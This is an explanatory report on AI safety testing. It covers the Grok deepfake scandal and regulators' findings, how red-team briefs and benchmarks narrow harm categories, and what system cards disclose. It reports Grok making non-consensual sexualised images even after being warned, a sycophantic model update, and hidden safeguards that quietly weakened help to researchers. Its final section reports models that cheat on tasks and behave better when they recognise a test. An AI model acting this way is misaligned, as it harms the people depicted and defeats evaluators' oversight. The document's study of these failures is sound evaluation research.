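| CCDH | About 3 million sexualised images, of which about 23,000 appeared to show children | An estimate for the 11 days from 29 December to 8 January |
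| Press reports | Over 6,000 sexualised deepfakes an hour, and 1.8 million in total | Estimates published by 8 January, the total counted from 29 December |
| AI Forensics | 53% of images showed people in minimal attire, and 2% showed someone who looked 18 or younger | More than 20,000 images from 25 December to 1 January, sorted by Google's Gemini model |
| X | 126 posts removed | Reports from users in Canada, up to 6 March |

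An average of 6,000 images an hour for 11 days would come to about 1.6 million, which is close to the press total but only about half of CCDH's. Different definitions of "sexualised" could explain much of the gap. CCDH's figure is the most quoted, but the Washington Post repeats it without explaining how CCDH reached it.

Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok* reports that AI Forensics researcher Paul Bouchaud started from 50,000 posts on X that mentioned Grok, so the study couldn't include images that people made privately and kept. Bouchaud found that 81% of the people in "minimal attire" appeared to be women, but that category includes pictures that the person shown had agreed to. The 2% figure doesn't measure child abuse images, because it includes people who looked 18 and isn't broken down by what they were wearing.

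The Canadian commissioner took no position on the exact number but concluded that the images included both abuse images of children and non-consensual images of adults. The companies didn't deny this. xAI couldn't give any breakdown for Grok's own app and website because it had no reliable way to produce one. This is a serious weakness, since xAI's framework relies on observing what users do.

### Restrictions that stopped halfway

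In early January Grok limited image generation to paying accounts. Critics objected that this only meant charging for the abuse. On 14 January xAI announced technical measures to stop the Grok account from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing, including for paying users, according to Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026). X also said it would block users from creating such pictures where they are illegal, and that xAI would do the same in the Grok app. The Washington Post later found that Americans could still make such pictures in the app.

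In AI Forensics' samples, the share of images showing people in minimal attire fell from over half to nearly 10% by 13–14 January. Most of this drop came too early for the 14 January measures to have caused it. The restriction to paying accounts is a likelier explanation, perhaps along with fading novelty.

The public numbers also excluded images generated in private. *Elon Musk's Grok Still Generates Nonconsensual Sexualized Images Despite X's Promised Curbs* (Gairola, 2026) describes a test, reported in early February, in which nine Reuters journalists in the US and the UK uploaded fully clothed photographs of themselves or colleagues and asked Grok to alter them. Grok continued to produce sexualised images even after the journalists warned that the person hadn't consented. The restrictions had reduced what was publicly visible on X more than what Grok would generate.

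xAI could have run this test before each of the three product changes. It required only a few consenting adults, with no special equipment or illegal material. Nobody could ethically repeat it with photographs of children, but if an image editor undresses a colleague who has said no, its developer has good reason to doubt the protections for everyone else.

### What regulators have found

Canada has gone furthest, with its Privacy Commissioner finding in June 2026 that X and xAI had broken federal privacy law. The Commissioner concluded that the companies needed express consent from the people in the pictures but had no process to get it, and that a reasonable person would not consider the practice appropriate.

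The companies had argued that users "bear primary responsibility" for what they generate, and that people used the tool for personal and artistic purposes. The commissioner replied that the companies had built the tool, hosted it and offered it as part of a business. Evelyn Douek, a professor at Stanford Law School, had drawn a related distinction about Meta's rules, between a platform letting a user post troubling material and producing the material itself. This distinction counts heavily against xAI, because its tool altered photographs rather than merely hosting them.

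By June, xAI and X had added several layers of safeguards, but Canada's privacy commissioner found that the companies hadn't shown that these worked, and he left the complaint unresolved. He recommended that X suspend the Grok function until comprehensive privacy protections were in place, according to JURIST's *Canada privacy watchdog says Grok generates explicit deepfakes without users’ valid consent* (2026). Canadian law doesn't let him force the companies to comply.

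Several other investigations have not yet produced findings on Grok. In the UK, the media regulator Ofcom opened a case against X on 12 January. Ofcom has since narrowed the case to illegal content and complaints, according to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), last updated on 14 October. The case no longer covers X's duties to protect children from legal but harmful material, after the company fixed a fault in its age checks that had little to do with Grok. In February, Ofcom also announced an audit of how X and Grok behave, planned for that month and March, according to Digital Policy Alert's timeline. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

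Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO (2026), is examining Grok's design choices and safeguards. It had reached no view when it announced the investigation in February. Ireland's Data Protection Commission (2026) began an inquiry into X the same month. French authorities searched X's Paris offices on 3 February (Branch 2026, *The Trump Administration’s Grok Dilemma*). The European Commission's investigation was still pending in December.

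In the United States, the attorneys general of Virginia and Oregon sued Musk's companies on 23 November under consumer protection laws. Virginia alleges that the companies removed standard safeguards to attract users to a lagging product, and that weak safeguards "were not a failure but a feature" (Rankin, 2026, *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*). SpaceX has owned xAI since February. Its AI subsidiary, SpaceXSI, replied that it had acted promptly when "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool, and it wants the authorities to prosecute them.

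xAI had already taken one of them to court itself. In July it sued a South Carolina man whom it accuses of using Grok to make child sexual abuse material, the first such case it has brought against a user, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*. The man may well be liable, but that wouldn't settle whether the company should have tested the product before he used it.

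### Did anything require a test?

No public xAI document clearly required the company to test image editing before launch. The August framework was in force when the button appeared, but a model could meet both of the framework's numerical conditions and still alter any photograph a user supplied. The framework also allows that the benefits may outweigh the risks that a benchmark identifies "for a particular modality and/or type of release". The acceptable use policy prohibited the abuse, but it applied to customers and didn't require xAI to check its product.

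xAI replaced the framework on 31 December, three days after it says it began investigating the images. The new version by xAI (2025) sorts model behaviour into the same three groups as before: vulnerability to abuse, worrying tendencies such as deception, and abilities that can serve good or bad ends. The June 2026 version by xAI (2026) keeps them. "Vulnerability to abuse" could easily include getting round a ban on sexualised deepfakes, so xAI could add a test without redesigning the framework.

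British law came closer to requiring one. The Online Safety Act requires X to assess the risk that users will encounter illegal content, and to update the assessment before making any significant change to its service, according to the Law Society Gazette's *British watchdog opens Grok AI illegal-content probe* (2026). A similar duty covers risks to children. Adding a button that sends almost any photograph on X to an AI editor looks like a significant change. But the law requires a written assessment, which a company might complete without testing the feature.

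The public can't tell whether X updated its assessment. In *Enforcement action against X (Twitter) under the Online Safety Act*, a reply to a freedom of information request, Ofcom refused to say whether X had submitted one. It added that platforms need not submit their assessments unless Ofcom formally asks for them, and that it had not penalised X over this duty.

Ofcom can pursue the images that people posted on X but can't investigate how the separate Grok service created them. The button led from X, which Ofcom regulates, to a website run by xAI. Ofcom decided in February that xAI was outside the scope of its investigation.

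The EU's Digital Services Act also required X, as a very large platform, to identify and reduce the risks from its services. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, examined X's three annual risk reports and found that none of them assessed Grok. One called the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item" with its controls under management. Vergnolle argues that X should have included Grok because it is either part of X or a related system. If the European Commission agrees, it would have a strong case that X left out a required assessment, even though no rule specified a particular test of the model.

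### Missed or overridden

It isn't publicly known whether xAI tested the editor for this kind of abuse before December. If it did, the test either missed an obvious failure or didn't change the decision to release. In a news release on the findings, the Privacy Commissioner of Canada (2026) said the image tool launched "without proper safeguards or sufficient consideration of potential privacy harms".

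The evidence shows that some people saw the problem coming. Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin interviewed more than half a dozen former employees of X and xAI for *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*, a Washington Post investigation. Two people told them that safety teams at X had repeatedly warned management, in meetings and messages, that its AI tools could let users make sexual images of children or celebrities. From the spring of 2025 onwards, a person who worked on Grok's image generator often saw requests to undress someone, and estimated that Grok complied about 90% of the time. In June, six months before the button appeared, a public complaint about such images drew more than 27 million views on X. xAI's framework describes this kind of public signal as a way to find risks quickly.

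X's older defences were also poorly suited to AI-generated images. The platform usually found child abuse images by matching them against a database of known ones, and a newly generated image isn't in any database.

It is less certain whether anyone overrode the warnings. Siddiqui and colleagues report that xAI relaxed its limits on sexual material while Musk pushed staff to increase the time people spent with Grok. But the warnings they describe were about X's AI tools in general. They don't identify anyone who objected to the "Edit Image" button and was overruled, or an executive who saw that it had failed a test and launched it anyway.

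The warnings may also not have reached anyone who could act on them. xAI's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025, and safety staff at X struggled to find out which xAI team to contact. Three of the senior employees responsible for preventing widespread harm announced in early December that they were leaving. Much of this account comes from anonymous former employees, and neither Musk nor the companies answered the Post's detailed questions. Still, the public complaint in June supports the central claim that the danger was visible, and xAI began recruiting more safety staff after the scandal.

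The best-supported conclusion is that people inside the companies knew of the danger and the companies launched without addressing it. A deliberate override is plausible but unproven. Records of the December launch decision would help show whether one occurred, and the state lawsuits may make some of those records public.

Meta's rule writers considered the harm and wrote detailed instructions about it, but some of those instructions were wrong. This was relatively easy to correct once Reuters had seen them, because Meta could delete a bad example. At xAI, by contrast, the ban was sound, but no public document connects it to a check on the product. Rewriting the usage policy wouldn't have helped. The company needed someone with the authority to delay releasing the button until Grok reliably refused requests that violated the ban.

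### The ban on nudification apps

On 2 December 2026 the EU began to apply a ban on AI tools that undress people in photographs. The ban also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). EU law therefore now covers part of this category, even for a developer whose safety framework leaves it out.

Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed another rule when it hadn't yet enforced the ones it had. The Digital Services Act already applied to X, and almost a year after the images appeared the Commission still hadn't reached a decision. But that law mainly covers the platform where people share the pictures, while the ban targets the tool that makes them, which Ofcom's powers didn't cover. The ban gives xAI a direct reason to test its image editor before the next update. It is much less relevant to a rulebook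 like Meta's, where the problem was what a chatbot could say to a child.

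## How red-team briefs and tests are written from harm categories

Developers have to test whether a product follows a ban such as xAI's on sexualised deepfakes, and much of that testing starts with a red-team brief. The brief turns a harm category, which may be a single word, into instructions about what to look for, which version of the model to test and for how long. Each of these choices makes the category easier to test but leaves part of it untested.

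### What a brief contains

Suppose a developer wants to test a chatbot for bad medical advice. The choices below are invented, and each is reasonable by itself.

| Part of the brief | What the developer chooses | What testers may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Harm in scope | Wrong drug doses | False reassurance about a serious symptom |
| Imagined user | Someone trying to trick the chatbot | A worried parent asking an honest question |
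| Model and access | An early version, text only | Mistakes in the voice mode added later |
| Time allowed | One afternoon | Advice that goes wrong over several weeks |
| What counts as a failure | A dose above the printed maximum | A normal dose of the wrong drug |
| Severity scale | Low, medium or high for each answer | A small error repeated to a million people |
| Who receives the result | The team training the model | The executive deciding on the launch |

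Most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems, even though the number of published taxonomies keeps growing, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026).

Test writers can easily imagine the wrong user because the term "red team" suggests an enemy. Microsoft's testers also play ordinary people who run into a failure by accident. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) argues that harmful content is probably worse when an innocent user receives it than when an attacker has worked to get it. It adds that most safety research nevertheless assumes an attacker.

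What red-teamers can learn depends on which version of the model they test. An early version without safeguards gives some idea of the underlying risk, but it may be less capable than the finished model. The released product shows how all the safeguards work together, but by then the public is already using it. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) therefore recommends choosing the version to suit the purpose of the test.

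In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods and found time limits ranging from thirty minutes to two weeks. Developers like short tests because they fit release dates and can find obvious flaws. Longer tests are more reliable but may delay a launch. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) also notes that a model can change so much over 20 business days that outside evaluators test something different from what the company releases.

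Even a good test may not affect a launch if nobody has decided how to use the result. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) advises developers to identify the decision a test will inform before they design it. Amazon does this for its most severe risks, according to a policy quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). If a model exceeds a critical threshold, the testers report to the senior vice president for model development, the chief security officer and the company's lawyers. Senior leaders then review the safeguards before deciding whether to launch. The quoted passage doesn't describe a similar process for findings that a model stereotypes people.

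### Three published methods

OpenAI, Microsoft and Google DeepMind have each published an account of their methods. The main difference is how much freedom testers get.

In OpenAI's account of red teaming with outside experts, company staff first choose the areas to test, based on early results, past policy problems and how they expect people to use the model. They then recruit testers with expertise in those areas. OpenAI prioritised natural sciences, cybersecurity and autonomous behaviour for GPT-4, but was more concerned with misinformation and bias for the image generator DALL-E 3. The instructions for testers describe the model, its existing safeguards and the priority areas. OpenAI often lets testers explore as they choose when it wants to discover new risks. More structured tests come with set threat models and a fixed reporting format. Testers usually record the conversation, the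 type of harm, its severity and their reasons for that rating.

Staff then decide whether each finding breaks an existing policy. If no policy applies, they may write one or change how they want the model to behave. They also turn some findings into repeatable tests. For DALL-E 3, they took prompts from the human testers and had GPT-4 write many more like them. A GPT-4 classifier then checked whether the language model that prepares requests for DALL-E 3 had refused the bad ones or rewritten them acceptably. The company can easily run such a test on every new version. But the new prompts are variations on what the first testers tried, so every later test can miss the same problems they did.

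Microsoft's red team starts from the harm a product could do in actual use and works backwards to how it might happen. The same language model needs different tests when used as a creative writing assistant than when used to summarise patient records. By October 2024 the team had run more than 80 operations on over 100 products. The red team looks for problems, product teams fix them, and partner teams run the standard safety benchmarks.

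The company was also working with experts in psychology, sociology and medicine to write guidelines for testing how chatbots respond to people in distress. The guidelines are much more detailed than a category such as "self-harm" because they include scenarios, examples of acceptable and risky replies, and possible harms sorted by severity.

Bullwinkel and colleagues explain why such harms are harder to score than ordinary security flaws. A tester can usually reproduce a security flaw and explain its cause, but a chatbot may give a harmful answer once and not again, for reasons nobody understands. People may also disagree about whether the answer was harmful.

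Google DeepMind's method gives testers the least freedom. Laura Weidinger, who led the company's 2021 taxonomy of risks, also led the work on STAR, a method that builds each tester's instructions from set parameters. Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024), in *STAR*, used up to five:

- **Rule:** the part of the content policy that the chatbot should be made to break.
- **Adversariality:** how hard to push, from low to high.
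- **Use case:** what the tester pretends to want, such as information or entertainment.
- **Topic:** a subject that the tester picks before starting.
- **Demographic group:** the target, if the rule concerns hate speech or stereotypes.

A computer fills in a template with random combinations of these values. Random assignment spreads the tests more evenly and lets researchers compare failure rates between groups without collecting more data.

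### The STAR experiment

In January 2024, 225 people used these instructions to hold 8,360 conversations with a proprietary chatbot. They spent 1,614 hours on this, or about 12 minutes per conversation. Two people then rated each conversation on a four-point scale from "definitely broke the rule" to "definitely didn't", and explained their answers. If their ratings were at least two steps apart, a third person read both explanations and gave another rating, and the researchers kept all three ratings.

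Most ratings of hate speech and stereotypes came from members of the group under attack, but the researchers also collected ratings from people outside that group for comparison. The table shows the share of conversations in which each kind of rater thought the chatbot had definitely or probably broken the rule.

| Rule | Members of the group | Outsiders | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 50% | 41% | Below 0.01 |
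| Stereotypes | 44% | 41% | 0.37 |
| Both together | 45% | 39% | 0.01 |

In the paper's text, the last figure for outsiders is 30% instead of 39%. That looks like a mistake, since outsiders flagged about 41% under each rule separately.

Weidinger and colleagues conclude that matching raters to the targeted group makes ratings more sensitive for both hate speech and stereotypes. The evidence supports this for hate speech, but the three-point gap for stereotypes could easily be chance. Matching testers to the targeted group didn't significantly change how often they got the chatbot to break the assigned rule. Members of the group succeeded in 26% of attempts and outsiders in 29%.

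The random combinations were more useful because they showed that the chatbot was more likely to stereotype women of colour than white men, even though it did not do significantly worse on any single race or gender. A brief that covered race and gender separately could have missed this.

STAR also tested the common belief that open-ended instructions lead to broader testing. It grouped its own conversations by subject, along with those from an earlier Anthropic exercise and a public contest at the DEF CON hacker conference. Conversations from the two open-ended exercises also clustered around a few themes, such as malicious requests and personal data. Testers seem to favour familiar attacks when they can choose freely.

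In none of the three red-teaming exercises did the problems closely match the failures that users reported. About 30% of the conversations that users flagged were grouped under advice and recommendations, compared with under 2% of the conversations in each exercise. The comparison is rough because the exercises had different aims and used different models. Still, it suggests that testers spend little time on the everyday requests that go wrong for users.

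### How wording changes the result

Automated testing has become much more common since these methods appeared. Of the 228 exercises and methods that Feffer and colleagues reviewed, 190 use an AI system for at least some of the attacks. People still write the instructions, so the researchers tested how much the wording matters.

The study used five real briefs, from Anthropic, Meta, the Korean university KAIST, the security company Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute. A language model rewrote each brief for three kinds of harm at three levels of detail, producing 45 briefs. For example, a brief might refer to physical harm in general, to loss of life, or to one specific way of causing death. The same AI attacker used each brief to make 100 attacks on each of five models, 22,500 in total.

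The broadest and the most specific briefs both led to more successful attacks than those in between. The briefs in between used a subcategory from a published taxonomy, so copying a taxonomy heading into a brief may be a poor way to find problems. Briefs with examples also did better, while those that defined the harm did worse.

The last two results are weaker evidence. The five original briefs differed in more than their examples and definitions, so the researchers couldn't fully isolate the effects of either. The attackers were also AI systems, and people may respond differently to the same wording. But the attacker and its method stayed the same throughout, so the experiment shows that a developer can change its reported failure rate just by rewriting the brief. Feffer and colleagues argue that nobody can interpret a red-teaming result without knowing the instructions the red team was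 given.

### Stereotyping, from taxonomy to system card

The same narrowing can happen to a harm that needs no secrecy. The example below combines published material from several organisations with an invented final step.

Harm taxonomies usually class stereotyping as representational harm, which occurs when a system shows some social groups less favourably than others, demeans them or fails to recognise that they exist. A stereotype can also be flattering, such as the idea that Asian children are naturally good at mathematics. A taxonomy entry describes what the model produces, but much of the damage happens later, when a teacher or an employer acts on the output, and a test of the model alone can't measure that damage.

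Google's content policy covers output that may have unfair or adverse effects on people, particularly in relation to protected characteristics. For STAR, the researchers put this into simpler words and assigned each tester a target group. They limited these groups to four racial labels, three gender labels and some combinations of the two, because testers can keep only so many instructions in mind. They did not assign targets by age, religion, disability or sexual orientation. All the participants lived in the United States and worked in English, so stereotypes that matter mainly elsewhere, such as those about caste, were unlikely to come up.

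**The scoring rule.** Raters judged whether the chatbot had broken the rule in each conversation. They disagreed about fictional stories with stereotyped characters, and members of the targeted group objected to flattering stereotypes more often than other raters did. Across all the rules, agreement between raters was 0.50, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A single failure rate doesn't show these disagreements, much as the two labels in Meta's rulebook didn't distinguish good replies from barely tolerable ones.

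Scoring one conversation at a time also misses stereotypes that appear only as a pattern. Microsoft's team asked an image generator for scenes with people such as a secretary and a boss, without specifying their gender. It ran each request 50 times and labelled the results by hand. A male boss with a female secretary in all 50 images would be strong evidence of a stereotype, while a single such image would not.

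Human testing is slow, so a developer that wants to compare many models may use a benchmark such as BBQ, the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering. A multiple-choice question of this type might describe a man and a woman leaving a meeting, and the model has to choose which of them took the notes. If the text gives no clue, the correct answer is "can't tell". The answers are easy to score, but the benchmark leaves out stories, pictures and long conversations. A model could learn to answer "can't tell" whenever the text gives no clue and still make every nurse in its stories a woman.

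In the system card, the developer finally publishes one line, "The model scores 96% on BBQ." A reader can't tell from it which groups the model made mistakes about, whether those mistakes followed a stereotype, or what score would have delayed the release. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) rated the detail of such reporting from 0 to 3. A bare benchmark score like this one still earns a 2, above the 0.77 that developers' own release reports averaged across seven kinds of social impact.

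Each step has a sensible reason. A developer could recover much of what is lost in these steps by publishing the definition, the list of groups and a few failed examples with the score.

### What practitioners report

People who do this work describe the same losses. For *Understanding and Meeting Practitioner Needs When Measuring Representational Harms* (2025), Harvey, Sheng and colleagues held hour-long interviews between June and August 2024 with 12 people who evaluate language-model systems, half of them at large technology companies.

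All 12 had rejected public tests because the tests didn't suit the product, and many built their own from private data. Some found that a test never defined what it was supposed to measure. One described getting a score and then having to decide "when will this number become problematic?" Half were uncomfortable using public benchmarks because a model might have seen the questions in training. Several also gave low priority to harms they didn't know how to fix, so a category can be dropped before anyone writes a brief for it.

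One participant's employer preferred a small set of cases that a system must pass before deployment. This would create a launch requirement for a harm that rarely has one, but the participant couldn't see how to reduce a large benchmark to, say, 30 cases.

The sample probably overrepresents people who had trouble with public tests. Harvey and colleagues emailed 73 strangers and got one interview, and many people declined because of confidentiality agreements. The study is good evidence that these problems exist but can't show how common they are.

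For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people who design, build or reuse the collections of prompts that developers use for testing. Professional background affected whether interviewees saw red teaming as open exploration or as sorting answers into categories. The researchers concluded that the way practitioners think about risk leads them to overlook who is using a model, in what setting and over how many exchanges. The STAR data support part of this conclusion, since even trained raters with the same written rule often disagreed about context.

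The most direct accounts of pressure come from China. *Organization Matters* (Ren, Cheon and Li, 2025) reports interviews with 17 people in or close to red teaming there, at companies, universities and government projects. Eleven described testing that began only after the software had been built, when a serious finding is expensive to fix. One tester recalled that on the fifth day of an exercise, his boss hinted that the team should let the defenders win. Another said that managers had stopped attacks on a weather system after his team found a flaw the defenders couldn't repair.

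Some testers worked from lists of banned words, one of which had four to five thousand terms. Such a list drastically narrows a harm category, because it misses harmful output that uses none of the words. When the researchers asked whom the testing was meant to protect, they got vague and inconsistent answers.

No documents confirm these stories. More than half of the participants had less than a year's experience, and conditions at their employers may differ from those at Anthropic or OpenAI. The wider complaint about timing is more credible, because *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* also gives release deadlines as a reason developers favour short tests.

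In September 2025, Reuel and colleagues interviewed 10 people at commercial and non-profit AI developers, without naming the employers. One person at a commercial developer said that bias was "not a priority right now" and that the company downplayed it because of the political climate. The same person said evaluations often happen only if they help people adopt the product, affect business metrics or are required by regulators.

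The researchers also examined 186 release reports, which partly support this account. Meta, for example, described its bias tests in detail for its early Llama models but only vaguely for its most recent release in the study. But the average score for reporting on bias across all developers rose from 0.32 in the second quarter of 2025 to 1.09 in the third, although the later figure covers only 11 models. Published reports also can't show whether a company stopped testing or just stopped publishing its results.

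Even a finding that reaches the right people may not lead to a quick repair. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) uses one firm's records instead of people's memories. Evaluators produced findings every fortnight, but the firm changed the live system only three times in the period studied. After an update in April, critical failures rose for six weeks before they fell. This suggests that the firm was limited more by its capacity to fix problems than by a lack of information about them, though saving up changes for a few large releases would leave the same record.

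Better red-team briefs wouldn't have fixed what went wrong with OpenAI's sycophantic update of April 2025, because the people responsible knew that expert testers were uneasy about it and released it anyway.

### Searching without a pass mark

The main criticism of red teaming is that it can reassure people without holding a model to any standard. Feffer and Sinha (2024) warn in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* that presenting it as a cure for every risk comes close to "security theater". A company can truthfully announce that a hundred experts tested its model for weeks, yet never specify which findings would have delayed the release. If the testers found little, the model may be safe, or the brief may have been too narrow.

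In *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues ask whose interests red teaming protects and who gets to define bad behaviour. They studied how people adapt red teaming to generative AI, drawing on 26 interviews and observation of three public events. In OpenAI's method, company staff generally make the first choice of subjects to test, and outside experts can then refine or broaden it. Ahmad and colleagues themselves conclude that red teaming needs thresholds set from outside and some way to hold developers accountable for what testers find.

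Defenders of open-ended testing reply that it finds harms that no list contains. While testing GPT-4o's voice mode, red teamers found that the model sometimes unintentionally imitated the user's voice. OpenAI then developed protections and a test that detects when the model departs from its approved voice. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that a benchmark can measure only the kinds of harm that people have already identified.

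This is a strong argument for letting some testers explore without a pass mark, but only until they find something. The developer then knows what the harm looks like and can decide what level is unacceptable before testing the next model, as Anthropic did when it set limits in advance for its biological uplift trial. A rule against regressions, like the one that would suit ChatGPT's self-harm tests, would also work after a result like STAR's if the developer tested the old and new models with the same brief and scoring rule.

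## What system cards and frameworks let an outsider check

To apply a rule against regressions, an outsider needs the old model's score, the new model's score and some idea of how the developer used them. System cards are the main public source for all three. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) confirms that safety tests inform whether a model is ready to deploy and which safeguards it gets. It also explains that when Anthropic calls a model safer than its predecessor, the company means that the model scored better on tests that someone built. To check that claim, a reader needs to know which tests were used, what score would have been too low, and what the company would have done about a score that low.

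### Late and missing cards

In spring 2025, developers released some models without a card, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March. On 2 April a Google DeepMind spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that the company had tested the model before release and that model cards were "forthcoming". Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) appeared on 16 April, about three weeks after the model, and left the results on dangerous capabilities to a separate report "coming soon". An expert on AI governance told Fortune that the card was "meager". Meta's card for Llama 4 drew similar criticism. OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1 because, it said, this was "not a frontier model".

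OpenAI's reason makes some sense if a company has already documented a more capable model. But a less capable model can still be easier to trick, and OpenAI alone decided what counted as frontier. Fortune raised a related problem with versions that developers tune for coding or cybersecurity, since these can behave very differently from the base model the card describes.

Anthropic and OpenAI each published a system card with their November 2026 releases, so an outsider can now read about the tests on the day the model comes out instead of having to wait.

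### Seven harms in four companies' reports

The table below covers the EU's four systemic risks and three harms from the usage-policy track. Entries for Anthropic's newest models rely on Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), which quotes the card at length. Entries for OpenAI's newest models rely on Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026). Entries that name an earlier model come from that model's card. For Google and Meta, the table uses Google DeepMind's framework report on Gemini 3 Pro and Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*. Gemini 3 Pro and Muse Spark are older than Gemini 4 and Muse Wonder, so the table compares how the companies report and doesn't rank their current models.

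| Harm | Anthropic, Fable and Mythos 5.2 | OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra | Google, Gemini 3 Pro | Meta, Muse Spark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN weapons | Expert teams on biology tasks. Below CB-2. Public version has biology filters | Biology tests. High for biological and chemical. Released with safeguards | Below critical level | Chemical and biological tests. Remaining risk "acceptable". Launched |
| Cyber offence | Cyber tests, but no threshold in the scaling policy. Public version has cyber filters | Critical. Released with safeguards | Below critical level | Remaining risk "acceptable". Launched |
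| Loss of control | Misalignment risk "low". Research threshold not met by this model | High for self-improvement. Released with more monitoring | Below critical level | Remaining risk "acceptable". Launched |
| Harmful manipulation | Tests of influence campaigns. No threshold in the scaling policy | No tier, so no rating | Study with 610 people. Below alert threshold | Not a framework domain |
| Child safety | Fable 5: problems handled largely through the system prompt | GPT-6 Astra: tests for users under 18. No public pass mark | Absent from the framework report | Outside the framework |
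| Mental health | Fable 5.1: mixed results on wellbeing | GPT-6 Astra: simulated conversations. No public pass mark | Absent from the framework report | Outside the framework |
| Bias | Fable 5.1: mixed results | GPT-6 Astra: no heading among the behaviour tests | Absent from the framework report | Outside the framework |

"Absent" and "outside" describe the documents. A company may well have run the tests and reported the results elsewhere or kept them private.

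All four companies attach a decision to the first three harms, although Anthropic has no written threshold for cyberattacks. In practice, the decision is nearly always to release the model with safeguards. Anthropic writes in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that it can offer Fable to everyone because of the model's safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. OpenAI gave GPT-6.2 Astra one Critical rating and two High ratings, and released it with what it calls its strongest safeguards yet.

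Outsiders can less easily see how the scores led to the ratings. Anthropic's biology exercise for Mythos 5.2 used two harmless stand-ins for weapons work, one on viruses that infect bacteria and one on rare-earth metals. Graders estimated that people would have needed 15 working days to reproduce the results without the model, up from 8.4 days for Claude Opus 5.5. Of the 32 participants, 27 thought they couldn't have finished within 16 hours without it. Yet no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic judged that the model was below CB-2. Mowshowitz agrees with that judgement, but he calls these assessments "ultimately a function of vibes" and complains that nobody outside Anthropic knows what number would have changed it.

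OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) is a little more helpful. Its contents list has separate headings for tests "used to assess" a particular level and for "additional informational assessments", so a reader can tell which results counted towards the rating. The headings don't provide a pass mark, but they do prevent the company from deciding which tests mattered after seeing the scores without disclosing which ones it chose.

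Meta has promised that its reports will give the reasons for its deployment decisions and explain where its tests fell short. In its report on Muse Spark, Meta found the remaining risk acceptable in all three domains. The *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* covers a version that runs several agents together and places it at the same risk thresholds. Meta's commitment to reassess a model when the software around it changes is useful because several agents together may be able to do what one could not.

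Google DeepMind publishes full results in its framework reports and summarises them in model cards. Its Gemini 3 Pro report calls its estimates of harm from CBRN scenarios "highly uncertain" and uses them mainly to decide which scenarios to look at first.

Manipulation is unusual because only Google connects a result to a written release rule. For the last three harms, developers report scores at most. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra applies age-appropriate limits "more consistently" for users under 18 than GPT-5.6 Sol did. This compares the model with an older one, so a reader can't tell whether either was good enough.

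Anthropic addressed Fable 5's child-safety problems through the system prompt, a remedy with a different weakness. A company can change a system prompt in minutes, so it is a reasonable way to fix a bad answer quickly. But the prompt is part of the product, not the model. Another business that builds an app on the same model normally writes its own prompt, so the fix may not reach its users. The people deciding on a launch would want to know how the model behaves both with and without the fix.

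### Cards that change after release

Developers edit cards after publication. OpenAI (2026) lists changes to the GPT-6 Astra card in a change log. On 22 September, almost three weeks after the card's date, it noted that it had updated some of its alignment tests and added the model's results on the new versions. Without that note, someone comparing Astra with a later model might have used scores from two different tests. Anthropic corrected the Fable 5 card two days after release, partly because several figures had the wrong model's name.

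One of Anthropic's edits recorded a change in policy. The Fable 5 card had disclosed safeguards on requests related to developing frontier language models, and users could not see when these were operating. The disclosure caused an outcry among researchers, who feared that Claude might give them worse help without telling them. In a statement to Wired, quoted by Willison, Anthropic said it had "made the wrong tradeoff" and would make the safeguards visible. It then noted in the changelog that the card's earlier text described the first version of the safeguards.

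This is probably the best recent example of a system card helping outsiders check a developer's decision. They read about a choice they would have struggled to detect by using the product, objected, and got it changed within days. This worked because the card described what the safeguard did, whereas they would have learned almost nothing from a score for it.

### When a model recognises a test

OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra, meaning that it more often seemed to recognise that it was being tested. A launch gate based on a test score works only if the model behaves in use roughly as it did in the test. If the model behaves differently when it notices a test, the score is a poor guide to how it will behave after release.

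In a small experiment, peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave models a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of attempts. When the prompt began with a sentence explaining that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same sentence barely affected Fable 5.1, whose rate fell from 57% to 53%. If a developer had required a rate below 10%, Fable 5.2 would have passed with the sentence and failed without it.

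The experiment took a couple of days, the comparison used a single environment, and the author calls the results very tentative. Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary programming task with exploitable flaws, which suggests that it behaved well elsewhere partly because it recognised obvious traps.

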